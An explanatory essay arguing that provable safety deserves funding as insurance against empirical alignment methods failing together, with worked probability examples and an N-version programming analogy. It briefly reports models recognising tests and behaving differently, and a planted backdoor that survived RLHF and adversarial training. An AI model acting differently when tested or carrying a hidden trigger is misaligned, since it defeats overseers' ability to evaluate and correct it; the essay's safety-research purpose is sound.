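# Funding provable AI safety as insurance against the joint failure of empirical alignment methods

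## Empirical alignment research and provable safety

AI alignment research looks for technical ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, especially catastrophic harm from very capable systems. Most of this research is empirical. Researchers train, test, supervise or examine the inner workings of neural networks and draw conclusions from what they observe. A much smaller group works on provable safety, also called guaranteed safe AI, which aims to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee that follows mathematically from stated assumptions. Some researchers and funders regard this work as insurance because they think it will probably fail but might still succeed if the empirical methods all fail together.

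### What the empirical agendas do

Training-based alignment changes a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) describes it as a default ingredient in many language models. People rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that the second network scores highly. In a variant, another AI system rates the answers using a written list of principles. In adversarial training, developers collect prompts that cause a model to give harmful answers and train it to handle them properly.

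Empirical alignment methods produce behavioural evidence of safety. In a typical evaluation, as described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), testers put a finite set of questions to the model, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. The developer releases the model if the rate falls below some threshold. In red-teaming, skilled people look for the worst output they can provoke. Both methods can show that a problem exists, but finding none gives little assurance, because users will try prompts that the testers did not. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A newer difficulty, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that models increasingly recognise some tests as tests and behave differently in them.

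Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that mean nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in writing and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The second copy can succeed only if the description contains information about the activation. When the researchers used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before its release, they found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its written output never mentioned this.

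This kind of evidence concerns the causes of behaviour, so it can reveal problems that don't appear in a model's answers, but it is not proof of safety. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. Hopes of fully explaining how networks work have also receded. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

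Scalable oversight deals with supervisors who know less than the system they supervise. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform it. Experiments have borne this out on some tasks but not others, as Dung and Mai recount. Researchers can score such experiments only where somebody knows the right answers, and must then extrapolate to tasks where nobody does. Theorems show that, under idealised assumptions, honest debaters can win even against much stronger opponents, but whether trained networks behave like these ideal debaters is an empirical question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier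 laboratory using these protocols in production.

Developers can also monitor a running system. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell whether it is working as intended. Monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions as they happen, though AISI adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

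In all of this work, researchers use the cases they have observed to predict cases they have not. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If it covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. That is a little generous, since a million miles without an intervention rules out only rates above about three per million at the usual 95% confidence level. The bigger problem is that the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test miles no longer represent the conditions the car faces. And if a system can detect that it is being tested and behaves well only then, its test results are very weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

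### The three parts of a safety guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The verifier must show that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

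The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. That is enough to prove some useful properties, such as that tiny changes to an image will not change the label a classifier gives it. But physical harm happens outside the program, so a proof about harm needs a world model. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. In messier settings, machine learning might have to generate the model, and human experts would audit it. The model must also represent uncertainty. Some uncertainties, such as a component's failure rate, come with probabilities. For those that don't, such as how people will act, the model can specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against every one.

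The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Control engineers routinely write specifications, such as that a drone must stay inside a given region or that a robot must not collide with anything. Specifications for open-ended systems are much harder to write. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured proxy for harm may match actual harm well enough in ordinary use but stop matching it once a powerful system optimises for the proxy.

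The verifier supplies the guarantee, which varies in strength. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker guarantee is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability, within the model, cannot be higher. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept estimates of such a bound that converge on the right value as computing time grows. Where a proof exists, the verifier can issue a proof certificate, which is evidence that the system meets its specification. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a small trusted program, a few hundred lines of human-written code, can check the certificate. People therefore don't need to understand the AI system or trust whoever or whatever found the proof.

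The guarantee may apply to the AI system itself or, in "gatekeeper" designs, to each output before it takes effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, researchers could not yet scale safety proofs to large models and had not tested them against many types of adversary.

### An example: balancing a power grid

Dalrymple lists balancing electricity grids among the possible early demonstrations of this approach. An AI controller could, for example, decide how much power each generator and battery delivers. Supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment. When the two differ too much, the grid's frequency leaves its safe band and protective equipment starts to disconnect parts of the network.

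The world model here consists of equations for how the frequency responds to an imbalance, together with the capacity of the lines, the failure rates of the power stations and the range within which demand can move. The specification requires that the probability of a blackout in any 24 hours stay at or below 1 in 100,000. The verifier proves, for every starting state and every pattern of demand that the model allows, that

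P(blackout within 24 hours, according to the model) ≤ 0.00001.

The proof covers situations no operator has ever seen, such as two particular power stations failing at once on a freezing evening, as long as the model allows for them. To support the same figure by testing alone, at 95% confidence, an operator would need about 300,000 days without a blackout, or some 820 years. A simulator could run through those days quickly, but the result would then depend on the simulator, which is itself a world model.

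The guarantee depends first on the model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for cases where it may not be. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 0.9999²⁴, or about 0.9976, over a day. Model error alone therefore leaves up to a 0.24% chance that the controller violates its specification, which is 240 times the blackout risk in the proof. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the guaranteed probability drops to about 0.42, which makes the guarantee close to worthless. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every model error as a violation. Even so, to keep the model's share of the daily risk to 1 in 100,000, the modellers would have to reduce the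 hourly chance of error to about 4 in 10 million.

The specification can also omit outcomes the operator wants to prevent. If it counts only the collapse of the whole grid as a blackout, a controller could be proved safe even if it keeps the frequency steady by cutting off a town. Hardware is another weakness, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they run on. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest watching the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if they appear.

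### What it means for an agenda to fail

A research agenda fails unless it produces a method that works on very capable systems that would be dangerous without it, is ready before developers deploy those systems, and gets used. RLHF makes today's chatbots better behaved, but the agenda behind it could still fail by this standard. Dalrymple reports similar doubts about quantitative guarantees. People commonly expect that the guarantees will not work, or that they would take too long and offer too little value compared with using frontier models directly.

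Modellers might never describe the electricity grid accurately enough to verify an AI controller, or they might do so ten years after operators have handed control to an unverified one. The method might also be ready on time, but operators might ignore it because an unverified controller wastes less power. Empirical agendas can fail in the same ways. For example, interpretability researchers could build a reliable detector of deception in neural networks, but developers might leave it off because it slows their products down.

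The failure of a research agenda is different from the failure of one deployed system. If a verified controller allows a blackout because somebody entered the wrong figure for peak demand, engineers correct the model and the agenda continues. An agenda can also fail without any accident, because nobody ever builds anything with its methods. The 1 in 100,000 above is a daily risk for one controller, calculated from a model. The probability that provable safety succeeds as a research agenda is a judgement about something that happens only once, so nobody can check it by counting trials.

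Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. RLHF, for example, has a failure mode wherever human raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Dung and Mai point out that a mathematical guarantee does not remove failure modes, because the formal statement of safety may be too narrow, or the verified system may perform too poorly for anyone to use it. A single condition that makes several techniques or research programmes fail together is called a common cause. If checking a piece of work turned out to be no easier than doing it, RLHF and debate would both become less reliable, since both rely on a judge.

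The safety tax is the performance, money or time lost by using a safety method. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of a proposal to build only AI at the 2010 level. This would prevent catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to give up so much performance. Defence in depth means stacking several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, as nuclear plants do by combining reliable equipment with surveillance and emergency plans. The protections usually operate at the same time, but Dung and Mai also see value in reserve methods that developers switch to when conditions change.

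## The argument for funding a dissimilar approach

The case for funding provable safety as insurance has five premises:

1. No single alignment method is reliable enough to depend on alone.
2. The empirical agendas share conditions under which they fail.
3. Provable safety does not share most of those conditions.
4. Provable safety has a non-trivial chance of succeeding where the empirical agendas fail.
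5. Provable safety receives less funding than that chance justifies.

The conclusion is that provable safety deserves more money even if it will probably fail.

If premise 1 is true, developers need more than one method, but a second empirical method might be enough. Premise 2 gives a reason to look beyond empirical methods, since a common cause could defeat several of them at once, and premise 3 identifies provable safety as a candidate. A research programme can fail for different reasons than the empirical methods and still have no chance of working, so premise 4 concerns the conditional success probability, which is the chance that provable safety succeeds given that the empirical agendas have failed. Premise 5 compares that chance with current spending, since even a promising approach may already have enough money.

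Provable safety is only loosely comparable to insurance. A fire policy pays out whenever the house burns down, but provable safety might well fail along with the empirical methods. Its value therefore depends on which failures of those methods it would protect against.

### From varied assumptions to uncorrelated failures

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) contains an early version of the argument, which was about research in general and did not mention provable safety. Krakovna pointed out that safety researchers are preparing for systems whose design, algorithms and objectives nobody yet knows, so some of their work will turn out to be useless. But if different teams start from different assumptions, it is more likely that at least some of them will be right.

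One such assumption is how closely future AI will resemble current AI. Researchers who expect a close resemblance tend to test today's systems, while those who don't tend to derive safety properties from first principles or look for alternative designs. Krakovna thought industry researchers assumed more similarity than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did, a non-profit known for mathematical work on the foundations of intelligent agents. Researchers also differ over whether to write objectives directly or have a system learn them from people, and over how abstractly to describe them. Combining approaches can provide a backup. Krakovna's example was to specify breathable air directly, because people's preference for it is obvious and stable, and to use more abstract methods for vague concepts such as harm. Air pollution is a form of harm, so if one description fails to cover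 it, the other may still do so.

Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions. MIRI's work was controversial, but it met this standard because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna wanted grantmakers to keep diversifying, and suggested they might screen proposals for quality and then choose among them by lottery.

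This test is much less demanding than the five premises. A grantmaker can apply it without asking whether the other approaches are likely to fail together or how likely the unusual one is to succeed. The test relies on the word "reasonable" in place of premise 4. It could justify giving MIRI some money, but it is little help in deciding how much, or whether the next unusual proposal deserves the money more.

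Still, one of the neglected assumptions on Krakovna's list, that general AI would be modular, is directly connected to provable safety. Modularity would allow some parts of a system to check others. Eric Drexler had done most of the safety work on this assumption, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit him with an earlier design that separated specification, problem-solving and the checking of solutions.

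*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written when Anthropic and Redwood Research were new, made a claim closer to premise 2. It described the newer alignment groups as different from MIRI but correlated with each other, because they all worked on related ideas within the current machine-learning paradigm. It argued that a world that survived advanced AI would have many more uncorrelated approaches.

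In that post, "correlated" means that the groups think alike, but the case for insurance depends on whether their methods would fail together. RLHF and its AI-rated variant are nearly the same procedure, yet a shortage of competent human raters would hurt RLHF more. Debate and interpretability have little in common technically, but both would fail if developers refused to accept any loss of performance.

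Dung and Mai define the problem in terms of failure modes, and as far as they know, nobody had studied it systematically for alignment techniques before. From a theoretical comparison of seven techniques, they tentatively conclude that many failure modes are common to several of them. They recommend that researchers often favour a technique whose failures are less correlated with the rest, even over one that fails less often. Whether to do so in a given case depends on how much more often the technique fails and how much less correlated its failures are. The case for funding provable safety despite its poor odds rests on the same principle.

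However, their comparison supports premise 3 only indirectly. The only safety-by-design proposal they examined was Scientist AI, a system meant to explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Scientist AI would still consist of neural networks, though trained in an unusual way, so a result about it may not carry over to a system with an explicit specification and a proof.

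### The case for provable safety in particular

In 2024 the argument gained a public funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs research that is unlikely to succeed without its intervention. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* was the thesis for one of ARIA's programmes. Dalrymple wrote that developers could not rely on the usual techniques to ensure safety, "even in combination", which covers premise 1 and part of premise 2.

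In an experiment cited by Dung and Mai, Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models that made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. RLHF, fine-tuning on well-behaved answers and adversarial training together failed to remove it. Because the backdoor was planted, the experiment shows that these methods can fail together but not how often they would.

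Dalrymple also asserted premise 5, reporting that very little research effort went into quantitative guarantees, even compared with AI safety as a whole. The programme was to address three common objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system could not compete economically, and that nobody would use one even if it could. Each is a reason to doubt premise 4. Dalrymple thought overcoming any of them would be valuable, but only overcoming all three would reveal a viable path to safe transformative AI. If each had an even chance and the outcomes were independent, the chance of overcoming all three would be one in eight, so someone could be fairly hopeful about each part of the programme and still expect the whole to fail.

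Another reason Dalrymple and colleagues gave for spreading the money is that nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger. They called for an "anytime" portfolio, named after algorithms that give a usable answer whenever someone stops them. Cheap methods like red-teaming provide weak assurance early on, while more expensive ones may provide stronger assurance later. Whenever a dangerous system arrives, developers can use the best methods available then. This argument does not depend on how correlated the methods are.

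The same paper predicted useful results along the way, even if the most ambitious proposals fail. Its examples include verified sensors, remote kill switches and geofencing, which confines a machine to a permitted area. These results make the research a better investment, but not all of them support premise 4. A verified kill switch could help if the empirical agendas failed and an AI system started to misbehave. A bug-free control program for a water plant is worth having even if those agendas succeed, so most of its value isn't insurance.

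Recent progress has made the part of premise 4 about the verifier more plausible. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports on attempts to have AI write code together with a proof that the code is correct. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, 44% in Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. These results don't show that anyone can write an adequate world model or a specification for a general-purpose system.

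The speed of AI progress also changed ARIA's plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway, and because it would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote a new version of Dalrymple's thesis in May 2026. Under this version, the £18 million saved goes to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

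ARIA therefore still funds the mathematics, but no longer justifies this mainly as a way to develop gatekeepers for frontier AI. Secure software and infrastructure would be useful even if the empirical agendas succeeded, so the programme is easier to justify but is a weaker example of a funder insuring against their failure.

Other funders have endorsed the general idea without singling out provable safety. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by AISI. OpenAI said that "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" would be especially important if today's dominant methods did not scale as expected. Its reasoning resembles Krakovna's, since it expects that fundamental breakthroughs may change the alignment problem itself. Much of OpenAI's internal alignment research goes into methods meant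 to keep pace with growing capabilities, so the grant serves as a hedge.

UK AISI also justifies the fund by arguing that present methods are probably insufficient for future systems. Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, favour provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that a solution must withstand optimisation pressure, and Goldwasser argues that AI is an attractive target for attackers. Both arguments support premise 3, because a proof can cover inputs that testers would miss.

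The same fund received more than 800 applications in its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 successful projects include Scientist AI and work by economists on rules and incentives for AI systems. The economists' work might also succeed where the empirical agendas fail. The portfolio argument favours provable safety over such alternatives only if an extra pound spent on it does more to raise the chance that something works when the empirical methods fail.

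### Two stronger claims

Some of the same sources make bolder claims that are easy to confuse with the portfolio argument. In their abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues argue for "the necessity of this approach to AI safety", but they later concede that it "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. Researchers might instead use automated interpretability to extract a readable decision procedure from a neural network, then prove that procedure safe without a separate world model. They suggest that this could be harder because a world model may be simpler than a good decision procedure, as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well, but they leave the question to experiment. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann, a co-author of the paper, also described a model-based approach as one way to get beyond testing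 and was not sure that it was the only one.

The portfolio argument does not require provable safety to be necessary. Even if empirical methods might be enough to make advanced AI safe, an alternative can be worth funding in case they aren't. If provable safety were the only way to succeed, it would make little sense to call it insurance. Someone convinced that it is necessary should want to move money out of any work that cannot contribute to a guarantee, whereas someone building a portfolio would keep funding the best empirical research. Krakovna's warning about putting all the eggs in one basket applies to provable safety as well.

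Provable safety can be worth funding even if it isn't the most likely route to safe AI. Dalrymple's thesis can give the impression that it must be, since its aim was to show that a gatekeeper could be "a viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. The portfolio argument can start from much lower expectations. Suppose the empirical agendas have a 70% chance of success and provable safety has 5%. Funding provable safety could still be worthwhile, depending on how much of that 5% falls within the 30% of cases where the empirical agendas fail.

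If testing and monitoring are sufficient for some kinds of AI system, provable safety isn't necessary for those systems, but funders might still want insurance for the others. A more serious objection to the portfolio argument would be that provable safety fails for the same reasons as the other approaches.

### Which premises people dispute most

Premise 1, that no single method is reliable enough, has wide support. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth when describing their approach to safety. Surprisingly, Dalrymple gives reason to doubt how much the insurance is needed. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad (Dalrymple's online name) discuss whether current models are already on course to become safe. Dalrymple argues that models trained on human writing have learned enough about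 human values that AI development, on its present course, will probably lead to an acceptable outcome. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview, Dalrymple puts the chance of catastrophe below 5% and says that training on written principles has made models better. The evidence comes largely from Dalrymple's own conversations with models, and Dalrymple admits that it can't be passed on to others.

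Even if Dalrymple is right, some of the case for insurance remains. In the dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple still calls a risk of 5–8% unacceptable and thinks reducing it is worth more effort. But that figure is an overall risk of catastrophe, which includes dangers other than the failure of the empirical agendas. The Cognitive Revolution lists biological misuse and a military first strike among the remaining dangers, and either could happen even if alignment research succeeded. Provable safety would have to help with those in another way, such as by securing critical infrastructure.

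The dispute over premise 2 is mostly about degree, since Dung and Mai found notable differences between techniques as well as shared failure modes. Premise 5 has become harder to judge. Dalrymple complained of neglect at the start of ARIA's programme, which The Cognitive Revolution puts at £59 million, more than twice the £27 million that the Alignment Project has for alignment research of every kind. Much of ARIA's money now supports general tools and secure software, so not all of it counts as insurance against failed alignment. Whether provable safety still needs more funding depends largely on its chance of success.

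Premises 3 and 4 are the most contested. Premise 3 is disputed because provable safety shares some weaknesses with RLHF, since both depend on people to convey what they want and on developers to accept the added burden. The main doubt about premise 4 is whether anyone can build good enough world models in time. Efforts to strengthen premise 4 can also weaken premise 3. Having neural networks draft the world models and specifications, as ARIA's programme proposes, can make success more likely, but the guarantee would then depend on people catching the networks' mistakes.

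## What correlation does to the value of another research bet

Dung and Mai illustrate the effect of correlation with ten safety techniques, each of which has a 0.1 probability of failing. Harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or 0.0000000001. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability remains 0.1. Nine of the ten techniques then add no protection, and a single technique with a 0.01 probability of failing would be safer than all ten together.

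An estimate that assumes independent failures can be far too low even when the correlation is far from perfect. Suppose a condition that defeats all ten techniques has a 1% chance of occurring, and their failures are otherwise independent. The probability of harm is then about 0.01, a hundred million times higher than if all the failures were independent. An eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly lower that probability, while one without it would halve the probability even if it worked only half the time.

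### Layers, research bets and financial portfolios

In this example, developers have already built the ten techniques and run them together as layers of protection in one system, so the techniques have to be compatible. Dung and Mai note that RLHF, weak-to-strong generalisation and interventions based on interpretability fit easily into how developers train models today. Debate is harder to add because it assumes that a system acquires its capabilities and alignment in the same process.

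A research bet is an investment in an agenda that may never produce anything usable. The agendas don't have to be compatible, because developers need only one that works. If provable safety succeeded and every empirical agenda failed, developers could rely on verified systems alone. A research funder wants to raise the chance of having any adequate method at all and can only guess how likely each agenda is to succeed, whereas engineers add safety layers to make an unlikely accident even less likely and can often measure how often each layer fails.

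Treating one successful agenda as enough is a simplification. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique could give enough protection against catastrophic risks. If a successful agenda provides only one layer of protection, provable safety would also have value when the empirical agendas succeed. The calculations below leave out that value.

Krakovna called this kind of spreading a portfolio approach, but diversification works differently in finance. An investor receives the sum of the returns on their shares, so correlation between the shares doesn't change the expected total, and diversification only makes the result less variable. In alignment research, a second success is worth much less than the first, so the chance of at least one success matters most.

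If two agendas each have a 50% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one, whatever the correlation. The chance of at least one success is 50% if the agendas always succeed or fail together, 75% if they are independent, and 100% if one always succeeds when the other fails. When one success may be enough, even a funder who doesn't mind risk should therefore care about correlation. Funders of vaccine portfolios face a similar problem, since they may need only one effective vaccine.

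### The value of provable safety beside the empirical agendas

Let A be the event that at least one empirical agenda succeeds, with probability pA, and let B be the event that provable safety succeeds, with probability pB. Adding provable safety to the portfolio matters only if B happens and A doesn't. The value of the extra bet, measured as the increase in the chance that at least one approach works, is therefore the probability of B without A.

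The correlation of success, φ, compares how often A and B happen together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

φ = [P(A and B) − pA·pB] / √(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

If A and B are independent, P(A and B) equals pA·pB and φ is zero. The square root puts the difference on a standard scale, on which φ never exceeds 1. Rearranging the formula gives the probability that both succeed:

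P(A and B) = pA·pB + φ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

Whenever provable safety succeeds, the empirical agendas either succeed as well or fail. Subtracting the joint successes from pB therefore leaves the value of the bet:

P(B succeeds and A fails) = pB(1 − pA) − φ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The term pB(1 − pA) is what provable safety would be worth if it were independent of the empirical agendas. The rest of the expression is the amount subtracted for correlation between them.

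Suppose, for illustration, that the empirical agendas together have a 60% chance of success and provable safety has a 5% chance. The square root is about 0.107. If the two outcomes are independent, provable safety adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which raises the chance that something works from 60% to 62%. The added value drops to about 0.009 if φ is 0.1, and to zero if φ is about 0.19.

With these probabilities, the correlation φ can't exceed about 0.19. It can reach 1 only if both outcomes are equally likely, and here one has a 5% chance and the other 60%. φ is highest when provable safety succeeds only if the empirical agendas do. A φ of 0.1 therefore means that provable safety has lost more than half its value, even though the figure looks close to independence.

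If φ is 0.1, provable safety would succeed in 6.8% of the cases where the empirical agendas succeed, but in only 2.3% of the cases where they fail. Multiplying that 2.3% by the empirical agendas' 40% chance of failure gives 0.009 again.

Now suppose a bet has a 30% chance of success overall but succeeds in only 5% of the cases where the empirical agendas fail. Its value is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, the same as that of the independent 5% bet, although φ is now about 0.45.

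| Bet added to a bundle with a 60% chance | φ | Chance of success if the bundle fails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% bet, independent | 0 | 5% | 0.020 |
| 5% bet, somewhat correlated | 0.10 | 2.3% | 0.009 |
| 5% bet that succeeds only if the bundle does | 0.19 | 0% | 0 |
| 30% bet, strongly correlated | 0.45 | 5% | 0.020 |

Low correlation therefore has no value of its own. If φ for the 30% bet were 0.40 instead of 0.45, that bet would be worth 0.03, more than the independent one, and following Dung and Mai's preference for less correlated techniques would be a mistake.

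The value also depends on how likely the empirical agendas are to fail. If their chance of success were 95% instead of 60%, an independent bet with a 5% chance of success would add only 0.0025 to the overall probability of success. People who are optimistic about current methods should therefore be willing to pay less for the insurance, even if they agree that provable safety is independent.

The formula can also be used to evaluate the trade-off in ARIA's proposal to have neural networks draft world models and specifications. Suppose using them doubled provable safety's chance of success from 5% to 10% but made it depend on some of the same things as the empirical agendas. If provable safety was previously independent of the empirical bundle, and the bundle had a 60% chance of success, the change would be worth making as long as φ stayed below about 0.14. At a φ of 0.1, the value of provable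 safety would rise from 0.02 to 0.025, but at 0.2 it would fall to 0.011.

### Easy and hard alignment

φ measures how strongly two outcomes are correlated, but not why. They may be correlated because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy or hard, and three empirical agendas are under way. Each succeeds with probability 0.7 if alignment is easy and 0.1 if it is hard, and their outcomes are independent for a given level of difficulty. These numbers are also illustrative.

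All three agendas fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 if alignment is easy and 0.9³ = 0.729 if it is hard. The overall probability of joint failure is the average of the two, 0.378.

A funder can now add either a fourth agenda of the same kind or an independent bet that has a 5% chance however difficult alignment is. Assume that they cost the same. The fourth empirical agenda adds

½ × (0.027 × 0.7 + 0.729 × 0.1) ≈ 0.046,

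while the independent bet adds 0.378 × 0.05 ≈ 0.019. More of the same is the better choice here, even though φ between any two of the empirical agendas is 0.375. Correlation does reduce the value of the fourth agenda. If all four had the same 40% average chance but were independent, it would add 0.086. But what remains is still more than twice the value of the independent bet.

The independent bet becomes more valuable than the fourth agenda if the empirical agendas have almost no chance of success in the hard case. If that chance is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the fourth agenda adds 0.014 and the independent bet adds 0.025.

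| | Each empirical agenda has a 0.1 chance if alignment is hard | Each has a 0.01 chance if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first three all fail | 0.378 | 0.499 |
| Value of a fourth empirical agenda | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| Value of an independent 5% bet | 0.019 | 0.025 |

This is because each failure is evidence that alignment is hard. Once three empirical agendas have failed, the probability that alignment is hard is at least 96%, which lowers the fourth agenda's chance of success. If each agenda has a 10% chance of success when alignment is hard, the fourth's chance falls from 40% to 12%. If each has a 1% chance, it falls from about 36% to 2.9%. The independent bet still has a 5% chance of success. With these inputs, the two options are equally valuable when each empirical agenda has about a 3% chance in the hard case.

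Two funders could therefore agree that the empirical agendas are strongly correlated and still disagree about what to fund. Suppose one gives a fourth empirical agenda a 10% chance of success if alignment is hard, and the other gives it 1%. Both expect it to fail in that case, but the first funder should prefer it to the independent bet however likely alignment is to be hard. The second should prefer the independent bet if the chance that alignment is hard is above about 31%.

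The independent bet has a built-in advantage because its chance of success stays at 5% when alignment is hard. Provable safety may not have that advantage. If its chance were 9% in the easy case and 1% in the hard case, the average would still be 5%, but its value would be only about 0.005 or 0.006, and the fourth empirical agenda would be better in both columns of the table. Even when the empirical agendas have only a 1% chance in the hard case, provable safety needs about a 2.7% chance there to match a fourth one. Whether its chance is that high depends on what makes alignment hard. A proof might still work if the problem is that AI systems deceive their testers, but not if researchers run out of time.

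### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's answer. In the 1980s, engineers were using a two-program variant to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The predicted gains in reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

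The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other and gave them a specification revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

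Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. All the common faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so distance did not prevent them.

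Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. This error made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in every case where the second did. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the task had been most difficult.

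About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the ones that many people make. If so, programs could become more reliable while their remaining failures became more correlated. Something similar could happen in alignment, where developers fix the problems their tests reveal and may be left with those that all their methods miss.

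Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students working without proper development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis and Michael Lyu also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before acceptance.

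In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not reported any test of whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults can miss many joint failures. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. The most useful evidence in the reply comes from a NASA experiment with 20 programs written at four universities. A group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, analysed those failures and also rejected independence. The critics may be right that better development methods would reduce shared faults, but they had no failure data showing that this would restore independence.

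Knight and Leveson's figures show that redundancy helped even though failures were correlated. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while groups of three using a majority vote failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about one. Correlation therefore made the groups fail roughly forty times as often, but they were still much more reliable than single programs.

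### Why separate teams are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs might fail together even if their programmers never communicated. They imagined the population of programs that people might write for a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, so θ(x) measures how difficult the input is.

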